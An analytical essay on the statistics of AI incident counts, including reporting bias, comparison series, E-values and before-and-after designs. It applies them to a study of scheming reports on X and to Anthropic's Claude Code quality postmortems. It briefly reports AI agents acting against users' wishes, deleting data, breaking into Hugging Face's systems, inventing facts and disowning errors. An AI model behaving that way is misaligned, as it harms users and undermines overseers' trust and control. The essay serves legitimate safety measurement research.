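Injuries per mile can also be a misleading measure, because a car with no passengers has fewer people to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved such a car. In Jang's comparison, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. They may also explain part of Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes per mile. A rate per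 passenger mile would measure the risk to riders more fairly.

When a company doesn't publish its mileage, rear-end crashes can be used to estimate how much its fleet drives. The car in front is often there by chance, so the number of times a fleet is hit from behind roughly tracks its driving. Jang divided the number of times driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle by the number of times they were rear-ended. The ratio was 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23, compared with 1 for human drivers.

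The method fails if a fleet's driving style affects how often other vehicles hit it, as abrupt braking might. Waymo's mileage makes it possible to check for this. *Rise of the machines*, the full IIHS study, found that, per mile, Waymos hit vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. Dividing these rates relative to human drivers, 0.09 by 0.60, gives 0.15, close to Jang's estimate. But the true ratio per mile is 0.09. The substitute understates Waymo's advantage because Waymos are also hit less often.

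Waymo's newer figures cover over 220 million miles through March 2026. According to EVwire, Waymo claims its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 48 expected from the human benchmark. Allowing only for chance variation, the reduction could be between roughly 82% and 99%. These totals combine many software versions, so they show how Waymo compares with human drivers but not whether any particular update made its cars safer.

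### An index of incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, tries to measure incidents relative to use for advanced AI as a whole, much like deaths per mile for cars. Its incident index averages the growth of four series: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Its usage index averages the growth in users of Gemini and ChatGPT, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that AI models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts double.

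From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350%. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%. The usage-to-incidents ratio rose about fivefold, although the appendix sometimes describes the fall in incidents per unit of use as a decline in that ratio.

Trout and colleagues checked the result by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. It rose sharply when they left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so that only company disclosures remained on the incident side. They attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023.

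These checks show that no single series accounts for the fall, but they cannot detect a bias that several series share. If AI failures became less newsworthy, or if volunteers and courts could not keep up with a more than fourfold annual increase in use, the ratio would fall without any improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that, in the AI Incident Database, growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater media attention. They also concede that the incident index is a weak measure, since it combines harms that happened, harms that companies prevented, and allegations in court.

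The size of the fall depends heavily on the unit of use. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the two years while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so entries per dollar fell by 91%. Only one of the comparisons takes both figures from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell only about 12%. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a company that gets better at finding violations will record more of them per message.

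## Comparison series, and how much bias would explain a rise away

Once an analyst has removed the false records and divided by exposure, any remaining growth in the count comes from a higher harm rate, a higher reporting probability, or both. A comparison series can help separate the two. It is a second count that shares the reporting biases of the first but should not respond to the suspected cause. If only reporting has increased, both counts should grow by the same factor.

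### A second count with the same biases

Suppose the invented assistant's genuine records, 36 before the update and 100 after it, all concern emotional harm, which a memory feature and a more agreeable tone might well cause. The same database also holds records of people who lost money because the assistant misread a tax table, 30 before the update and 60 after it. The update didn't affect how the assistant reads tax tables. The tax records doubled because use grew by a factor of 1.6 and the reporting probability by a factor of 1.25. Dividing the growth in the first count by the growth in the second gives 2.78/2 = 1.39, which is how much the harm rate rose. In symbols, with C for the comparison count,

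(R₂/R₁) ÷ (C₂/C₁) = h₂/h₁.

Exposure and reporting probability cancel, so the analyst doesn't need to know either.

The division works only if exposure and reporting changed by the same factor for both kinds of harm and the suspected cause did not affect the comparison harm. The table shows what the analyst would conclude if one of these conditions failed. The 36 and 100 records of emotional harm and the true rise of 39% stay the same throughout.

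| What happened | Tax records before | Tax records after | Estimated factor for emotional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 30 | 60 | 1.39 |
| Only emotional harm became more likely to be reported | 30 | 48 | 1.74 |
| The update made tax errors 20% rarer | 30 | 48 | 1.74 |
| The update made tax errors 39% more common | 30 | 83 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the update caused both kinds of harm, but the comparison shows neither. The two middle rows have identical counts, so an analyst who suspected a problem could not tell from the records which condition had failed.

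The conditions also conflict. If two harms are alike, the same people will probably report them for the same reasons, but an update that causes one may well cause the other. A memory feature shouldn't affect tax errors, but tax errors are so unlike emotional harm that a journalist who covers chatbots and mental health won't write about them. Emotional harm from a rival's chatbot might be a better comparison, since the update cannot have altered the rival's product and press interest in the subject should affect reports about both. But a big release draws more attention to one company than to its competitors. Volunteers with limited time may also spend the quarter entering cases of emotional harm and leave out the tax cases, in which case the comparison series will grow too little.

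Even a perfect comparison series adds chance variation. With 36, 100, 30 and 60 records, a 95% interval for the factor of 1.39 runs from 0.78 to 2.48, so the analyst could not rule out that the harm rate had stayed flat or fallen.

### Negative controls

Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a negative control. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, took the name from laboratory biology, where an experimenter repeats a procedure without its active ingredient and expects no effect. One of their examples is Jackson and colleagues' study of flu vaccination in about 72,500 people aged 65 and over. The vaccinated were 44% less likely to die than the unvaccinated during the flu season, but 61% less likely to die before it, when there was hardly any flu for the vaccine to prevent. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get the vaccine.

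The flu study also shows why detecting a bias is easier than correcting for it. Any comparison that the bias affects can help reveal it, but removing it by division requires a comparison that it affects by the same factor. The relative risk of death for vaccinated people was 0.56 during the flu season and 0.39 before it. Dividing the first by the second, as in the assistant's case, gives 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine made old people 44% more likely to die. More likely, the health advantage of the vaccinated shrank as the months passed, so the bias was not the same in both periods.

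Lipsitch and colleagues also describe controls that replace the suspected cause instead of the outcome. If a company renamed its chatbot without altering it and complaints surged, the surge would show that an announcement alone can attract complaints. The New Zealand thyroxine scare came close to such a test, because the tablets changed but kept the same active ingredient.

### The reporting odds ratio

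Drug regulators receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug, so they compare drugs using the reports alone. Analysts can use the same method on a database of AI incidents. For example, an analyst might want to know whether a hypothetical coding agent, A, destroys users' data unusually often.

| | Data loss | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 30 | 70 |
| **All other products** | 100 | 900 |

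If a, b, c and d are the four cells, read along the rows, the reporting odds ratio is

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = ad/bc.

The odds ratio here is (30 × 900)/(70 × 100) = 3.9. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/30 + 1/70 + 1/100 + 1/900) = 0.24, which gives a 95% interval of 2.4 to 6.2. Drug safety researchers commonly treat a lower limit above 1 as a signal worth investigating.

Agent A's exposure cancels because it appears in both a and b. Reporting also cancels if the chance that an incident is recorded equals one factor for the product multiplied by another for the kind of harm. A famous product can therefore attract more reports of every kind of harm, and data loss can attract more reports whichever product causes it, without distorting the ratio. Attention to a particular pairing of product and harm does distort it, as when there is a lawsuit over data that agent A deleted. Drug safety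 researchers call this notoriety bias.

The ratio also depends on the records for other products. Suppose agent B becomes notorious and adds 300 records of data loss and 100 of other harms to the bottom row. Agent A's ratio falls from 3.9 to 1.07, even though agent A hasn't changed. This effect is called masking, and analysts can check for it by recalculating the ratio without the product that dominates the category. Duplicates can have the same effect. If Shaffer Shane and colleagues had not merged the 112 posts about one deleted inbox, those posts would have made up an eighth of their accepted reports.

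A product can also mask its own problems. If agent A caused every kind of harm twice as often as before, a and b would both double and the ratio would stay at 3.9. For drugs, *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (Rothman, Lanes and Sacks, 2004) recommended treating the reports as a case-control study and using as controls only events that the drug is not thought to affect. Likewise, the comparison harm must not respond to the suspected cause, and the analyst has to judge whether it does using information from outside the database.

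### The study of posts on X

In their study of scheming, Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the 32 days from 12 October 2025 with the 32 days to 12 March 2026. They used two comparison series. One counts posts that passed the first, permissive screening for scheming. The other counts posts that mention AI together with a negative reaction, such as an angry emoji.

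| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth | Incident growth divided by this growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 | – |
| Posts on the theme | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

The study's appendix gives the growth in negative posts as 1.39 instead of 1.3 and doesn't explain the difference. Using 1.39 would lower the last figure to 3.5. With either number, incidents grew much faster than negative posts.

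Neither series meets both conditions well. The posts on the theme come from the same platform and search as the incidents, which helps match the reporting biases. But the study also drew its incidents from these posts, and the screening kept posts that seemed to show AI acting deceptively or against users' wishes. If models had begun to scheme more, people would have posted more on the theme, and dividing by 1.7 would remove part of the real effect. The number of negative posts about AI is less likely to be affected by scheming, but many of these posts are presumably complaints about a wrong answer or a poor picture, so a shift in how programmers share their coding agents' output would hardly change the count.

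The factor of 2.9 therefore measures growth that neither general complaint nor talk about the theme accounts for. Several things could fill it.

More people may have used agents, or used them for longer tasks. A plain chatbot cannot delete a production database, so many of these incidents should be compared with the number of agent runs, which neither series measures. Anthropic said in February 2026 that weekly users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had doubled since the start of January. OpenAI said the same month that use of Codex, its own coding agent, had doubled since mid-December. Neither statement covers the whole four months between the two windows, and the number of runs could have grown much more than the number of users.

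New products also gave agents more things they could damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine releases or groups of releases between November 2025 and March 2026, including OpenClaw, a framework for agents that can act in a user's email and other accounts. The search terms include "openclaw" and "moltbook", names that came into common use only during the study. If the researchers chose the terms late in the period, the search may have found complaints about the newest products more reliably than complaints made in October.

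Better evidence in the posts would also raise the count. The scoring instructions give a post zero if it contains no transcript, and a post needs clear evidence to reach the threshold of 5. If users learned to attach their agents' full output, an incident that would have scored 3 in October could have scored 5 in March. A change in the classifier's false-positive rate could also have contributed. The remaining possible explanation is that the models became more prone to act against instructions.

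The table below shows how strongly the conclusion depends on agent use. It divides the growth in incidents by several assumed growth factors for agent runs. One column is for the case where posts on the theme grew because people became more willing to post, and the other is for the case where their willingness did not change.

| Growth in agent runs | Incidents per run, if people became 1.7 times as ready to post | Incidents per run, if readiness to post did not change |
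|---|---|---|
| None | ×2.9 | ×4.9 |
| Doubled | ×1.4 | ×2.5 |
| Tripled | ×0.95 | ×1.6 |
| Grew fivefold | ×0.57 | ×0.98 |

If agent runs tripled and people became more willing to post about incidents, then agents became slightly less likely to produce such an incident per run. A fivefold increase in runs would explain the whole rise even if reporting had not changed. The companies that run these agents could say which row is closest to the truth.

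### What the significance tests test

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report very small p-values. Their main test, the Mann–Whitney test, pairs each day in the first window with each day in the last and counts how often the later day had more incidents. Counting ties as half, the later day had more in 1,017 of the 1,024 pairings, which gives a p-value of about 5 in a trillion. Chance variation around a constant daily rate therefore could not plausibly have produced the rise.

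They also fitted a regression to all 152 days, which gave growth of 47% a month. When they controlled for both comparison series, the growth fell to roughly 27% a month and remained significant. A version that allows for more variation between days than the simplest model does still gave a p-value of 0.006. These tests may understate the role of chance, because they treat the days as independent, but one viral story can prompt similar posts for a week.

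Still, the rise in the records is real, and the appendix reasonably concludes that general growth in talk about AI does not explain it. But a p-value only compares the data with what chance would produce, so a small one does not rule out other causes, such as a tripling of agent use. If every incident in both windows had come from the same unchanged model, with more users in March, the p-values would have been just as small. Collecting ten times as many posts would have made them even smaller.

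In the body of the study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues similarly write that their method cannot determine how inclined different models are to scheme or "reliably track changes in propensity over time". They name wider deployment of agents, heavier use and changed reporting as alternative explanations. They are more hopeful that the counts can indicate changes in prevalence, the total amount of scheming. That is reasonable if reporting stayed stable, but even a true rise in prevalence could come entirely from increased use.

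The classifier's output may already contain a better comparison series. For each post it scores, the classifier records whether the behaviour was a mundane error, whether the post includes a transcript, and which model was involved. Posts about mundane errors should become more common as people use agents more and share more screenshots, but not as agents become more inclined to scheme. If these posts also grew nearly fivefold, increased use and reporting would probably account for most of the rise in scheming reports.

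More capable models may make fewer ordinary mistakes per run, which would hold the comparison series down and exaggerate the growth in scheming. Mistakes and disobedience are also hard to tell apart, so a small change in how the classifier labels posts would move some from one series to the other. Even so, counting ordinary mistakes comes closer to meeting both conditions than counting angry emojis does.

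### The count after March

The centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the centre's release of 28 August. It recorded 338 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

The near doubling from June to July returned the daily count to about its level in the earlier study. July's 306 incidents come to 9.9 a day, compared with 5.3 in June and 10.0 between 9 February and 12 March. If a growing inclination to scheme had driven the whole rise up to March, that inclination would have had to drop sharply by June and then recover. This is possible, since developers do repair their products, but attention and enthusiasm for new products rise and fall more easily. The observatory may also have changed its methods between the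 two periods, which would make the levels hard to compare.

Publicity is an obvious possible explanation for a rise in reports in July. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, led a newsletter for more than 60,000 subscribers with the story. Many people who post about misbehaving AI on X must have heard about it. Publicity is a more likely explanation if reports rose only after the disclosure. A rise in the first half of July would need another cause.

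We cannot determine the order of events from the published totals, because the figures for July and for the 30 days from 9 July to 7 August overlap by 23 days. The table gives two invented histories that match both totals exactly.

| | 1–8 July | 9–15 July | 16–31 July | 1–7 August | July total | 30-day total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise began before the disclosure** | 80 | 70 | 156 | 112 | 306 | 338 |
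| **Rise began with the disclosure** | 42 | 37 | 227 | 74 | 306 | 338 |

In one history, the count reaches about 10 a day by the start of July, well before the disclosure, and jumps again in August. In the other, it stays at June's level until 15 July, jumps to 14 a day and then starts to fall, as it might after a burst of publicity. Daily counts would distinguish between the two histories, and daily counts of posts on the theme would show whether general discussion rose at the same time. Even if the rise began on 16 July, that would not prove that publicity caused it, because agent use may have been growing too.

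### How large the bias would have to be

When no comparison series is good enough, an analyst can calculate how large a bias would have to be to explain the result away, then judge whether a bias that large is plausible. Cornfield and colleagues used this argument in 1959 against the idea that a hidden trait, such as a hormone, explained why smokers got lung cancer more often. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. To explain this by itself, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait.

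In the invented assistant's case, genuine records grew by a factor of 2.78 and exposure by 1.6. If the harm rate did not change, the reporting probability must have risen by a factor of

2.78/1.6 = 1.74,

for example from 2% to 3.5%. The true factor was 1.25, so a change in reporting did not in fact explain the rise away. An analyst without that knowledge would have to decide whether 1.74 is plausible. For a news-based database it is. An improvement of less than 10% at each of the six filters between harm and record would be enough. If nearly all incidents already reached the records, as when aircraft hit wildlife, reporting could not rise that much and the result would stand.

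The threshold is uncertain if the analyst has not removed the false records. If up to 20% of either quarter's records are false, reporting would have to grow by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.3 to explain the rise away.

### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a standard measure of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. For the assistant, a confounder might be a growing share of users in crisis, who are more likely to come to harm with any version. The E-value for a risk ratio RR above 1 is

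E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio of 1.74, the E-value is 2.87. If reporting had stayed constant, a larger share of users in crisis could explain the whole rise only if, for example, those users were 2.87 times as common in the later conversations and 2.87 times as likely as other users to come to harm. If either ratio were lower, the other would have to be higher.

The E-value (2.87) is higher than the risk ratio (1.74) because a confounder has to be associated with both the exposure and the outcome. A change in reporting multiplies the count directly, so a 1.74-fold increase in reporting would be enough to explain the rise away. Quoting the E-value as the strength of reporting bias needed to erase the result would make the result look much more secure than it is.

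Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) criticised the E-value in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*. The formula's only input is the risk ratio, so the E-value adds no information, and readers may be reassured by a high E-value without asking which confounders exist. Having only one input also prevents researchers from choosing convenient assumptions to improve their score, but someone still has to compare the E-value with what is known about the subject.

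In the study of posts on X, the ratio of 2.9 has an E-value of about 5.2, which assumes that both links are equally strong. But the link between using an agent and having such an incident is probably far stronger than 5.2, because many of the incidents could not happen without an agent. Agents' share of AI use would then have to grow only a little more than threefold, rather than 5.2-fold, to account for the entire 2.9.

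### Giving the bias a range

Probabilistic bias analysis replaces the single threshold with a range of possible biases. The analyst gives each unknown quantity a probability distribution and draws from it many times, as in the simulation behind Mengesha and colleagues' verdicts. The analyst then corrects the result with each draw, and the spread of the corrected results reflects both chance and uncertainty about the bias.

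Suppose the analyst knows the assistant's genuine records and exposure but has to guess how much the reporting probability changed. If we account only for chance, the 95% interval for the factor of 1.74 runs from 1.2 to 2.5, which seems to establish that harm per conversation rose. The table adds three analysts' guesses about the change in reporting, all with the same relative uncertainty.

| Guess for the growth in reporting (95% range) | Estimated change in the harm rate (95% range) | Probability that the harm rate rose |
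|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (0.65–1.5) | 1.74 (0.98–3.1) | 97% |
| 1.3 (0.85–2.0) | 1.34 (0.75–2.4) | 84% |
| 1.7 (1.1–2.6) | 1.02 (0.57–1.8) | 53% |

The same records leave one analyst nearly certain and another at about even odds. This is the main objection to the method, and running the program a million times would not answer it, because the extra draws only describe the analyst's guess more exactly. More incidents would not help much either. Even if the counts were so large that chance no longer mattered, the middle analyst's range would still be 0.87 to 2.0. An analyst can also make the range too narrow by treating biases as independent when they rise together, as reporting and false records might after a scandal.

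These objections apply more strongly to the usual alternative, an interval that allows only for chance, because it assumes that the reporting probability did not change at all. In the bias analysis, the guess is at least explicit, so a critic can replace it.

The best way to improve the guess is to find data on reporting. The assistant's tax records doubled while its use grew by a factor of 1.6, which suggests that reporting grew by a factor of 1.25. Because there are few tax records, the 95% range is wide, from 0.8 to 1.9. Using this range in the bias analysis gives an estimate of 1.39, with a range of 0.78 to 2.48, the same as dividing one series by the other. An analyst who doubts that people report tax errors and emotional harm in the same way can widen the range, but would have to judge by how much, because the tax records don't measure that difference.

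## Before-and-after comparisons around a known change

The three analysts who guessed at the growth in reporting compared two quarters and did not use the date of the update. The date matters because, if the update did harm, the harm rate should change when the update reaches users. Wider use, growing awareness of AI harms and a slow shift in what people ask a chatbot usually raise a count over months, so they are unlikely to cause a jump in a single week. But knowing the date does not help separate the effect of the update from the effects of anything that arrives with it, as publicity often does.

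### Comparing a system with its own past

The simplest design compares the rate before and after the change. Attributing the whole difference to the change assumes that the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. This assumption fails for the invented assistant because the reporting probability and the share of false records also rose.

An interrupted time series makes a weaker assumption. It uses many earlier readings to estimate where the rate was already heading, usually with a regression such as

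Y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D_t + β₃D_t(t − T) + ε_t.

Here Y_t is the number of records per million conversations in week t, T is the week of the change, D_t is 0 before that week and 1 from then on, and ε_t is random variation. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the weekly trend before the change. The level term, β₂, is the jump at the change. The slope term, β₃, is how much the weekly trend increases afterwards.

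Suppose the rate starts at 3 and rises by 0.1 a week, and an update in week 13 adds a jump of 1.5 and a further 0.2 a week. The average is 3.65 over the 12 weeks before the update and 7.45 over the 12 weeks starting with its release. A simple comparison attributes the whole difference of 3.8 to the update. The regression attributes 1.2 of that to the earlier trend and 2.6 to whatever happened in week 13.

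The level and slope terms can also help identify the mechanism. A looser filter takes effect at once, so it should change the level, while a memory feature that accumulates notes should change the slope. A jump followed by a decline might come from curiosity about a new release, or from a faulty release that the company repaired without announcing it.

The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the change. Unreliable records undermine this assumption most seriously when the announcement of a change prompts people to report. Reports then jump in week T, the week of the change, and the regression includes that jump in β₂, the change in level, as if it were harm. Late entries pull down β₃, the change in slope, because the newest weeks are incomplete.

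### Comparing users with and without the change

Difference-in-differences adds a group that did not get the change. Suppose the company gives the memory feature only to paying users. Their records rise from 4 to 9 per million conversations, a factor of 2.25, while other users' records rise from 4 to 6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing the first factor by the second gives 1.5. Subtracting the increases instead gives 3 extra records per million, but division suits incident records better because the reporting probability multiplies the count. Unlike in the comparison of emotional harm with tax errors, both groups can suffer the same harm, so press interest in chatbots and mental health should affect both.

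This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the change. If the company advertises memory to paying users and they become 1.5 times as ready to complain, while the others do not, their complaints would rise by a factor of 1.5 relative to the others' even if memory caused no additional harm. News stories also rarely mention which plan a victim was on, so usually only a company that can link complaints to accounts can make this comparison.

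A staggered rollout makes it easier to separate the effect of a change from the effect of its announcement. Suppose the company announces a memory feature in week 1 and switches it on for three groups in weeks 1, 3 and 5. If complaints rise in each group only when that group gets the feature, the feature is the likelier cause. If complaints rise in all three groups in week 1, publicity is the likelier cause. The analyst has to assume that the company did not schedule the groups according to how their users were already faring, and that switching the feature on for each group did not bring its own publicity. Harm from memory may also still be growing in the earliest group when the last group gets the feature. If records are then rising by two a week in both groups, subtracting one rise from the other gives an effect of zero. The analyst should therefore compare each group only with groups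 that don't have the feature yet.

If a company randomly assigns which users get the change, the groups don't differ systematically beforehand. They may still report harm differently, because users who see a "new" label may look harder for faults. The company therefore has to conceal the assignment where it can and measure harm the same way in both groups.

Such an experiment also has to be much larger when incidents go unreported. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 180 to 250 incidents per million conversations at the 5% significance level, the company would need about 700,000 conversations in each group if it could see every incident. If only 2% of incidents were recorded, it would need about 34 million. Both figures assume that conversations are independent, and repeated conversations with the same users would raise them.

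### Withdrawing a change and bringing it back

Drug safety specialists check whether a reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug (dechallenge) and whether it returns when the patient resumes (rechallenge). In AI, the equivalent of dechallenge is a rollback, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Rolling back a change helps show whether it caused the harm if its effects wear off once it is removed and nothing else ended at the same time. Companies tend to withdraw changes when complaints are at their worst, and an unusually bad week is often followed by a better one anyway. Users may also take a public rollback as a sign that the problem is over and stop complaining, whether or not it is. If the change involved memory, some of the harm may persist after the rollback.

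If the incident rate rises when a company makes a change, falls when the company reverses it and rises again when the company restores it, coincidence is a less likely explanation. But if the company announces each switch, reporting could follow the same pattern even if the rate of harm doesn't. Deliberately restoring a change that may have injured people is hard to justify, though engineers can test it on stored conversations without exposing anyone.

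### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of changes that made its models perform worse. Both concern poor answers and faulty code rather than injury, but they are useful here because they give dates, affected groups and fixes. The more recent, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces complaints about the company's coding agent to three deployment changes.

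On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before acting. Some users had been waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent at medium effort but had responded with much less delay. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

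On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept discarding it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

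The changes reached different users at different times. The table shows when at least one of them would have affected a user of Opus 4.6, the main model at the time.

| Type of use | 4–25 March | 26 March–6 April | 7–9 April | 10–15 April | 16–19 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default effort, no idle sessions** | Worse | Worse | Normal | Normal | Worse |
| **Default effort, resumes idle sessions** | Worse | Worse, for two reasons | Worse | Normal | Worse |
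| **High effort set by hand, no idle sessions** | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Worse |
| **High effort set by hand, resumes idle sessions** | Normal | Worse | Worse | Normal | Worse |
| **Direct use of the API** | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

An analyst who could sort complaints into these rows would have a strong test, with an unaffected group for comparison and several separate starts and stops. Without the sorting, the effects of the changes are hard to separate. Suppose 5% of sessions involve a return after an idle hour and the bug doubles complaints in them. Total complaints then rise by only 5%, which ordinary weekly variation can hide. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March and at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, because overlapping changes obscured the real decline.

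The size of a slice is also easy to misjudge. Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on the postmortem, the programmer Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in fresh ones. He had 11 of them open as he wrote.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, which changed how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

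Anthropic added the length limits to the system prompt on 16 April, the same day it released a new model, Opus 4.7. A before-and-after comparison around that date would therefore have mixed a training change with a deployment change. Anthropic separated them by ablation, removing one line of the prompt at a time and repeating the tests. The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new weights could not be its only cause.

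Anthropic states that the API and the inference layer, which runs the model, were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the same of the model weights, which is consistent with Anthropic's account but goes slightly beyond its wording. Outsiders cannot directly check either claim, nor can they easily check whether a repair has been made. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found the length limits still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. If the limits were still there, any fall in complaints just after the announcement would have been a response to the news. InfoQ also treats the success of that user's workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the workaround targeted five failings at once, and the user judged the results knowing that it was on.

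Changes to plans and prices may also have contributed to the complaints, because people who resent a price may be quicker to report a fault. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic tested a change to its subscription plans on around 2% of new sign-ups and reportedly moved enterprise customers to usage-based prices.

### One developer's session logs

An analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions found a decline before Anthropic published its explanation. The developer posting as benvanik (2026) notes in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* that Claude wrote the analysis from the developer's own data. Both InfoQ and TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* attribute an analysis with matching totals to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD, who posted it on GitHub.

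The logs cover 30 January to 1 April and don't depend on anyone complaining. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the good period, up to 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

The analysis blames reduced thinking and ties the decline to a feature that hides Claude's reasoning from the logs, but its own weekly figures show that most of the fall in reads per edit came before the hiding began. The share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March and 100% by 12 March, which the analysis describes as a precise match with the fall in quality. Reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before 5 March. By the week of 23 March the ratio was 2.0, so about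 four fifths of the fall had come by mid-February. An interrupted time series centred on 8 March would have shown a steep earlier decline and little sign of a new one.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the feature hides reasoning from the user without changing it, and suggested that Claude had mistaken hidden reasoning for a lack of reasoning. His reply addresses the claim about hiding but not the rest of the analysis. The developer had estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block, which had a 0.97 correlation with the length of visible reasoning. The estimated length had already dropped by 67% by late February, when all the reasoning was still visible.

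Cherny offered two causes for that earlier drop. Opus 4.6 had arrived on 9 February with adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, and Claude Code had moved to medium effort on 3 March (4 March in the postmortem). Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the drop. After reading five transcripts from another user, whose effort was set to high throughout, Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking had given too little reasoning to some turns. In the turns he cited where Claude invented facts, it had not reasoned at all. He suggested switching the feature off. That user did so and reported similar failures, while someone else in the discussion reported a huge improvement, though both knew which setting they were using.

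The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among its three causes, so most of the decline in this developer's reading ratio has no agreed explanation. The launch of Opus 4.6 changed both the weights and the way they were run, and the effects of these two changes cannot be separated in the logs. InfoQ says the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the logs end 15 days before the length limits appeared and cover only the first week of the idle-session bug.

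The developer's own work also changed. The developer ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in March. Recorded requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341, though the developer typed almost the same number of prompts. About a quarter of the March requests came from agents that other agents had started, partly to do research. Delegating the reading in this way could lower some measures of care without making the work worse. The baseline is also only two weeks long because most of January's logs were lost.

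A script that caught Claude giving up early or disowning errors fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. The developer wrote the phrases it searched for in response to particular failures, so the script may not have existed for much of the earlier period, which could explain part of the increase. Measures that cover both periods show a smaller change. Corrections for disowning errors rose from 6 to 13, and the share of the developer's prompts that expressed frustration rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

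Still, the logs were persuasive evidence that something had got worse, and Anthropic later confirmed several real faults. The logs could not show why, because a new effort setting and the hiding of reasoning were introduced within days of each other. Because the rollout was staged, the logs from 7 and 8 March contained both hidden and visible reasoning. Comparing their estimated lengths on those days would have given the developer a better test, since similar lengths would have counted against hiding as the cause. An investigator needs one consistently measured series to detect a decline, and to identify its cause also needs a comparison in which the suspected changes do not all happen together.

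### Three serving faults in August 2025

The earlier account, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), concerns the software and hardware that run the models. From 5 August, a routing fault sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August unintentionally increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

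On 25 August, a faulty configuration began putting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into code. Anthropic withdrew it on 2 September. At about the same time, an improvement to how Claude selects tokens (the pieces of text it generates) exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug could drop the most probable token. Since December 2024, a workaround for a related problem had been suppressing the bug without the engineers knowing. They removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause of that problem.

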